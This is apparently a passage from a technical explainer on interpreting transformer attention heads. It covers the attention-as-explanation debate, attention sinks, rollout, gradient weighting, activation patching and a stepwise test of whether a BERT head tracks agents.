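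Lorsa's units are not fully independent either, because groups of 64 or 128 share queries and keys. Most of the units are never active. He et al. also failed in early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed one another's queries or keys, the kind of link the voice example depends on.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weight matrices into simple parts, trained so that the model needs few of them on any input. A four-layer model with 67 million parameters used an average of 205 of about 10,000 active parts at each token. The parts in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even attention to the previous token, which looks like the work of a single positional head, was spread across several. One pair of parts detected "it" followed by a form of "to be", which is a grammatical pattern rather than a semantic role.

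This decomposition is also incomplete. When the researchers kept only the parts that their method marked as necessary, prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, the level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The model is far smaller than Llama or Claude, so its heads may share work more or less than theirs do.

Another approach looks for a chosen feature inside a head. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match a query in one respect with keys that don't, while keeping everything else the same:

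$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

Here $q$ and $k$ are row vectors, so each product is a matrix, and the main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head encodes the match. In small trained heads, the method recovered the correct number of directions when the head had enough coordinates for all its features; otherwise, the features overlapped and the count was wrong. The researchers also used the method to find directions for word categories in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. For roles, one could compare the keys for "tiger" as agent and as patient across different constructions.

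Anyone running such a test would still have to decide whether "agent" is one feature or many. Luger and colleagues met this problem in a Claude 3.5 Haiku head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. The head also acts on sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue, with a different set of features active in each case. But its key matrix maps features for different kinds of relevant content close together, so they think it probably has one general function. Checking Denning's head the same way could show whether it treats a giver and a puncher alike. If its key matrix maps them far apart, the head may be specific to givers, and other verbs may depend on other heads.

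## What can be inferred from attention weights

Suppose that a head gives "tiger" 80% of its weight when it updates "punched". This number could serve as evidence for three different claims.

| Claim | What it means for this head | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Where the head looks | It attends to "tiger" because the tiger is the agent | Weights from many sentences, compared with simpler rules such as distance |
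| What the head moves | It adds information about the agent to the vector for "punched" | The value vectors, and a test of what the head's output contains |
| What the output depends on | The model would name a different attacker without this attention | An intervention on the head |

Attention maps leave out the value vectors, so they can't show what information a head moves. They also leave out everything the model computes afterwards, so they can't show what the output depends on. A dispute that began in 2019 was mostly about whether attention weights explain a model's outputs.

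### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and updates a vector after each word. A single attention layer then combined these vectors into one, which the model used to make its prediction. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights as the reasons for a prediction.

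If the most heavily weighted words were the reasons for a model's output, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings by two other measures, the gradient of the output with respect to each word and the change in the output when that word was left out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 for gradients and about 0.30 for leaving words out. On newsgroup posts, it averaged at most 0.14 for either measure. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, τ for gradients rose to about 0.65 on both kinds of text.

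They then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and left the rest of the model unchanged. The prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction.

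A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. If the model gives the vector at word $t$ a score $s_t$, the predicted probability is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Suppose that the recurrent network has spread the evidence over three words, so that their scores are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. Any attention weights at all then give a probability between 0.870 and 0.891. The results for hospital notes fit this account. A few words in a note can be nearly decisive evidence of diabetes, and when the model had predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change its prediction.

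Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. Zeroing the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than zeroing a random one. But in their recurrent models with attention over sentences, zeroing the largest weight changed the predicted category in only about 9% to 14% of documents.

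They also removed items one after another until the prediction changed, comparing removal in order of gradient with removal in order of attention weight. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the prediction sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

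Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had found new weights separately for each text, with no model that would produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number. The weights can therefore change in 177 independent ways without changing the output, so finding such a change is unsurprising.

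They therefore trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the predictions of the normal model while attending to different words. Its loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

Here TVD measures the difference between the two models' predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours different weights.

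Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the attention weights by giving them to a simple classifier that processed each word without its context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this classifier. The table gives F1 scores, with $\lambda = 0.001$.

| Task | Normal model | Adversary | Simple classifier, equal weights | Simple classifier, normal model's weights | Simple classifier, adversary's weights |
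|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

On film reviews, the adversary was as accurate as the normal model, but the simple classifier did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. The normal model's attention therefore highlights informative words, but the adversary shows that a recurrent model can reach the same predictions without its attention highlighting them. Attention weights can provide useful information about the text, but they don't establish that the prediction depended on the highlighted words.

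Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models whose attention weights were always equal. On two news-topic tasks, F1 fell by less than 0.01. Learned attention weights can hardly explain a model's predictions on these tasks, because the model performs about as well without them.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

Transformers also mix information from different tokens. By BERT's final layer, only about a tenth of the influence on a typical token's vector comes from that token's own input, so attention weights in late layers don't measure how much the model attends to the original words.

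Attention weights are harder to change without affecting the output in a BERT head than in the recurrent classifiers. The classifiers reduced a whole text to one number, whereas a BERT head's output has 64 coordinates, which leaves little room for such changes on short sentences.

Only attention can move information between words in a transformer, whereas a recurrent network has already done this before its attention layer starts. Changing one head often makes little difference, because other heads may do the same work, but changing many at once can make the model fail. For example, Llama-2-13B could no longer predict text when it could not attend to the first four tokens.

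Whether training an adversary produces different attention weights also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated this training, which worked for classification but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head of causal language models. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones. Llama-3.2-3B got worse, but that result rests on only two runs.

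Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the contents of their vectors and not through the attention they receive. That conclusion is too strong, because information in one token's vector can reach another token only through attention. The experiment shows that a moderate, uniform increase in attention doesn't help, which would be expected if the heads already drew enough information from these tokens. The researchers also didn't check whether the weights had changed at the longer distances.

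They also argue that a steep fall in attention with distance doesn't predict poor retrieval of facts. Their best evidence is that OPT-1.3B beat Llama-3.2-1B by 84.0% to 58.5% at 80 tokens. But attention falls less steeply in OPT, so this comparison fits the prediction they reject.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) shows a clearer mismatch between attention and effect on the output, in a transformer trained on sequences from number theory. The positions for the primes 11 and 13 got the most attention, but in a patching test the position for 31 had the largest effect, and the position for 11 was not in the top ten. The position for 31 received less than 1% of the weight in the head shown. One could correctly infer from the attention weights that primes mattered, but not which ones.

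For what a head moves, the best recent figures come from *Contribution Weights*, which projects each token's weighted vector onto the direction of the layer's output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

A negative value means that the token's contribution opposes the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in these contributions across all tokens. Excluding the first token raised this to 44.9%, and multiplying the weight by the cosine raised it to 83.4%. With the sink excluded, attention weights are a fair but incomplete guide to what a head moves, and the direction of the value vectors matters more than their length.

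In tests on four language models, the researchers removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest. Contributions predicted the resulting damage better than attention weights did, whether or not the weights were combined with vector length. The researchers left out attention sinks because removing them does so much damage that it would have distorted the comparison.

### Filtering out special tokens in NLLB-200

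Researchers often delete sinks from the attention map. Mutisya and Mugane (2026) did this in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* for the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. They translated 1,000 English sentences into four African languages and measured how the decoder distributed its attention over the source sentence.

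| Translation into | End-of-sentence and other special tokens | Language tags | Punctuation | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 16.5% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 9.2% |

The researchers first noticed the problem because of language tags, which tell the model what language a text is in. Tags and punctuation together get at most 5.4% of the weight, and the end-of-sentence token gets nearly all the rest of the weight that the filter removes. Elsewhere, the paper gives the language tag's share as 40% to 45%, which contradicts these measurements. In translations into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, ordinary tokens received 17% to 20%.

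The filter gives each source token $j$ a number $m_j$, which is 0 for special tokens, tags and punctuation and 1 for everything else. It then rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1:

$$a_j^* = \frac{a_j m_j}{\sum_k a_k m_k}$$

Mutisya and Mugane apply this separately to every head at every step of the translation, then average the results. They report a score called similarity, the cosine between a sentence's average attention weights and uniform weights. As it translated, the model received either a correct translation or its own output as input.

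| Decoder reads | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 36.7% | 70.7% |
| Its own output | 28.7% | 53.8% |
| Difference | 8.0 points | 16.9 points |

The scores nearly double, but the name "similarity" is misleading because the measure only shows how evenly attention is spread. Deleting one very large weight makes almost any set of weights more even. For example, if one token in a 22-token sentence gets 83% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the score is 26%. Deleting that token raises the score to 100%, whatever the other words mean.

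Filtering doubled the gap between the two conditions mostly by scaling up both scores. The higher score was 1.28 times the lower one before filtering and 1.31 times afterwards, so the doubling is also less informative than it looks. Mutisya and Mugane interpret the gap as more diffuse attention when the model reads its own output, but by their definition a lower score means more concentrated attention.

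They also compare languages by entropy, a measure of how spread out the attention is, and base an account of Somali word order on the result. They report entropies between 6.50 and 6.89 bits. Attention over 22 tokens, the average length of their source sentences, can't have an entropy above about 4.5 bits, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on the comparison.

### Does rescaling exaggerate tiny weights?

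Filtering divides each remaining weight by the total share of attention that ordinary tokens had before filtering. For Luo, where that share averaged 9.2%, this multiplies the weights by about 11. If a head puts 99.9% of its weight on the end-of-sentence token, filtering multiplies the remaining weights by 1,000, so a nearly inactive head can appear to attend strongly to particular tokens.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that in their German-to-English models, the value vector of either the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop was close to zero. When the decoder attends to that token, it takes almost nothing from the source sentence and relies on the English words it already has. After "ladies and", for example, it hardly needs the German to produce "gentlemen". For prepositions and similar words,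 the decoder put more than half its attention on these final tokens 49.1% of the time, compared with 12.4% for main verbs. Deleting the tokens from the attention map would hide this reliance on the English words.

Yet even tiny weights can indicate the right word. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà masked the final tokens and used the largest remaining weight to match each English word with a German one, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3%, slightly better than the 41.4% that Kobayashi and colleagues got by including the length of the vectors.

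Adding up the raw weights across steps before removing the sink and rescaling keeps idle steps from counting as much as active ones. Suppose that a noun gets 0.80, other words 0.10 and the sink 0.10 at one step, and that they get 0.001, 0.009 and 0.99 at another. Removing the sink and rescaling at each step first gives the noun an average of 49%. Adding up the weights first gives it 0.801 out of 0.910, or 88%. Reporting the sink's share alongside this figure shows how often the head was active.

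### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to trace attention back through all the layers to the input words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads in each layer to get one map $\bar{A}^{(l)}$, mix it equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual stream, and multiply the results:

$$R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I$$

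The entry $R_{ij}$ adds up all the routes from input token $j$ to token $i$ in the last layer.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They compared raw attention and rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, with the effect of blanking out each word. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, presumably because its input vectors do not yet mix information from different words. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to judge sentiment, the correlation with gradients was only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

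Rollout ignores the values and feed-forward networks, so a sink can dominate it. Suppose that in every layer of a causal model, "tiger" and "punched" each put 0.9 of their weight on the start token and 0.1 on "tiger". After two layers, rollout attributes 70% of the vector for "punched" to the start token and 5% to "tiger". After ten layers, the start token's share is 99.7%, even though its vector contains nothing about who punched whom.

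Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours early tokens in causal models. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and compared it with a method that changes attention and measures the effect on the output. In finding the part of a passage that supports an answer, rollout scored an average precision of 23.1, and the other method scored 73.7.

Rollout also gives the same map for every possible answer, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers, so it can't show why a model chose "tiger" over "panther". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) sensibly treats the result as a description of the combined attention maps, not of how information moves through the model.

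### Attention weighted by gradients

Gradients can make the map depend on a particular answer. Let $F$ be the model's score for "tiger". One simple version multiplies each weight by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that weight:

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i} \cdot f(x_j)\Big)$$

The right-hand side includes the attention weight, the vector that the head moves, and how strongly the answer responds to that vector. A sink with a short vector therefore gets a low score even if it receives 90% of the attention. Serrano and Smith tested this product in their classifiers and found that it often identified smaller sets of decisive items than attention weights did. *GMAR* (2025) instead uses gradients to set how much each head counts in a rollout for image models.

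The method can mislead because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the probability of "tiger" is $\sigma(10)$, or 0.99995, and one head contributes 12 to the score of 10. The gradient of the probability is so small there that the method estimates the head's effect at about 0.0005, but removing the head would lower the score to −2 and the probability to 0.12. Using the score instead of the probability avoids this error, but other parts of the network can flatten out in the same way. Gradients also can't predict that a backup head will take over when the first is removed.

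### Activation patching

The 2026 review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes the dispute over attention as one reason researchers turned to interventions. The most specific of these is activation patching, which copies a head's output from one prompt into another with a different correct answer.

For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.90 to "tiger" as the attacker after "The tiger punched the panther" and 0.10 after "The panther punched the tiger". If inserting one head's output from the first prompt into the second raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, the head's effect is 0.20, a quarter of the 0.80 difference between the prompts.

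A patched output bundles together where the head looked and what it took from there. To separate them, the experimenter can insert only the attention weights and keep the second prompt's values, or do the reverse. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) instead combines the head's effect $\lambda_n$ on example $n$ with the weight and value length of each token $t$:

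$$TI_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n\, \alpha_{n,t}\, \|v_{n,t}\|$$

This ranks tokens by how much they contribute to heads that matter. But a token whose contribution is identical in both prompts can get a high score, even though it can't have caused any of the effect.

Patching also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions that the model was trained to handle. Ordinary language models are not trained for such interventions, so part of a patch's effect may come from the unusual combination of vectors. A control patch from a prompt with the same answer helps to measure this part. In Quirke's arithmetic experiment, the control had as large an effect as the real patch.

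A head can contribute to a model even when removing it has little effect. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that the effect of removing a component depends on its interactions with the rest of the model, and that a duplicate or backup head can hide a head's contribution.

### Testing the claim "this head finds the agent"

Suppose someone finds that a BERT head often attends from verbs to their agents, and claims that BERT uses the head to work out who did what. Each of the following steps could refute the claim.

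1. Compare the head with distance. Count how often the verb's largest weight, leaving out sinks, falls on the agent, and how often the best fixed distance would find it in the same sentences. If the head does no better, there is no reason to think that it responds to agents.
2. Report the sink's weight separately, at verbs and at other words. An agent head should be more active at verbs. If the sink takes 99% of the weight there too, the head is probably idle, and only an unusually long value vector for the agent could rescue the claim.
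3. Multiply each weight by the length of the token's vector $f(x_j)$. The claim is in trouble if another word usually contributes more than the agent, because the head then mainly moves something else.
4. Use reversible sentences in the active and the passive, such as the four about the tiger and the panther, and report the two separately. A head that tracks subjects would be right in every active sentence and wrong in every passive one. Its average of 50% would look like guessing, but the separate figures would show that it follows grammar.
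5. Choose the head on some constructions and test it on others. If BERT-base's 144 heads all guessed independently between two nouns in 100 sentences, the best would still be right about 63% of the time. If accuracy drops to 50% on the new constructions, the original result was luck or depended on a narrower pattern.
6. Intervene on the head. Give BERT "The panther was punched by the tiger. The attacker was the", followed by a blank, and swap the head's weights on the two animals when it updates "punched".

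If BERT uses the head in the way claimed, the swap should make "panther" more likely. The effect is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{tiger})}{P(\text{panther})} - \log\frac{P_{\text{swap}}(\text{tiger})}{P_{\text{swap}}(\text{panther})}$$

A positive number means that the head helped BERT choose the tiger. The experimenter should average it over many sentences and repeat the swap in heads that showed no preference for agents. If those heads have the same effect, the effect is not specific to this head.

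If $\Delta$ is close to zero, another head may have compensated. Repeating the swap with the attention weights of all later heads fixed at their normal values would prevent those heads from shifting their attention in response. If $\Delta$ is still close to zero, that would be strong evidence against the claim that BERT relies on this head, although the head might still attend to agents.

A large $\Delta$ supports calling the head an agent head only if the same swap has little effect on a question that doesn't involve roles, such as which animal the sentence mentions first. If the swap changes that answer just as much, the head carries more general information about the two animals.
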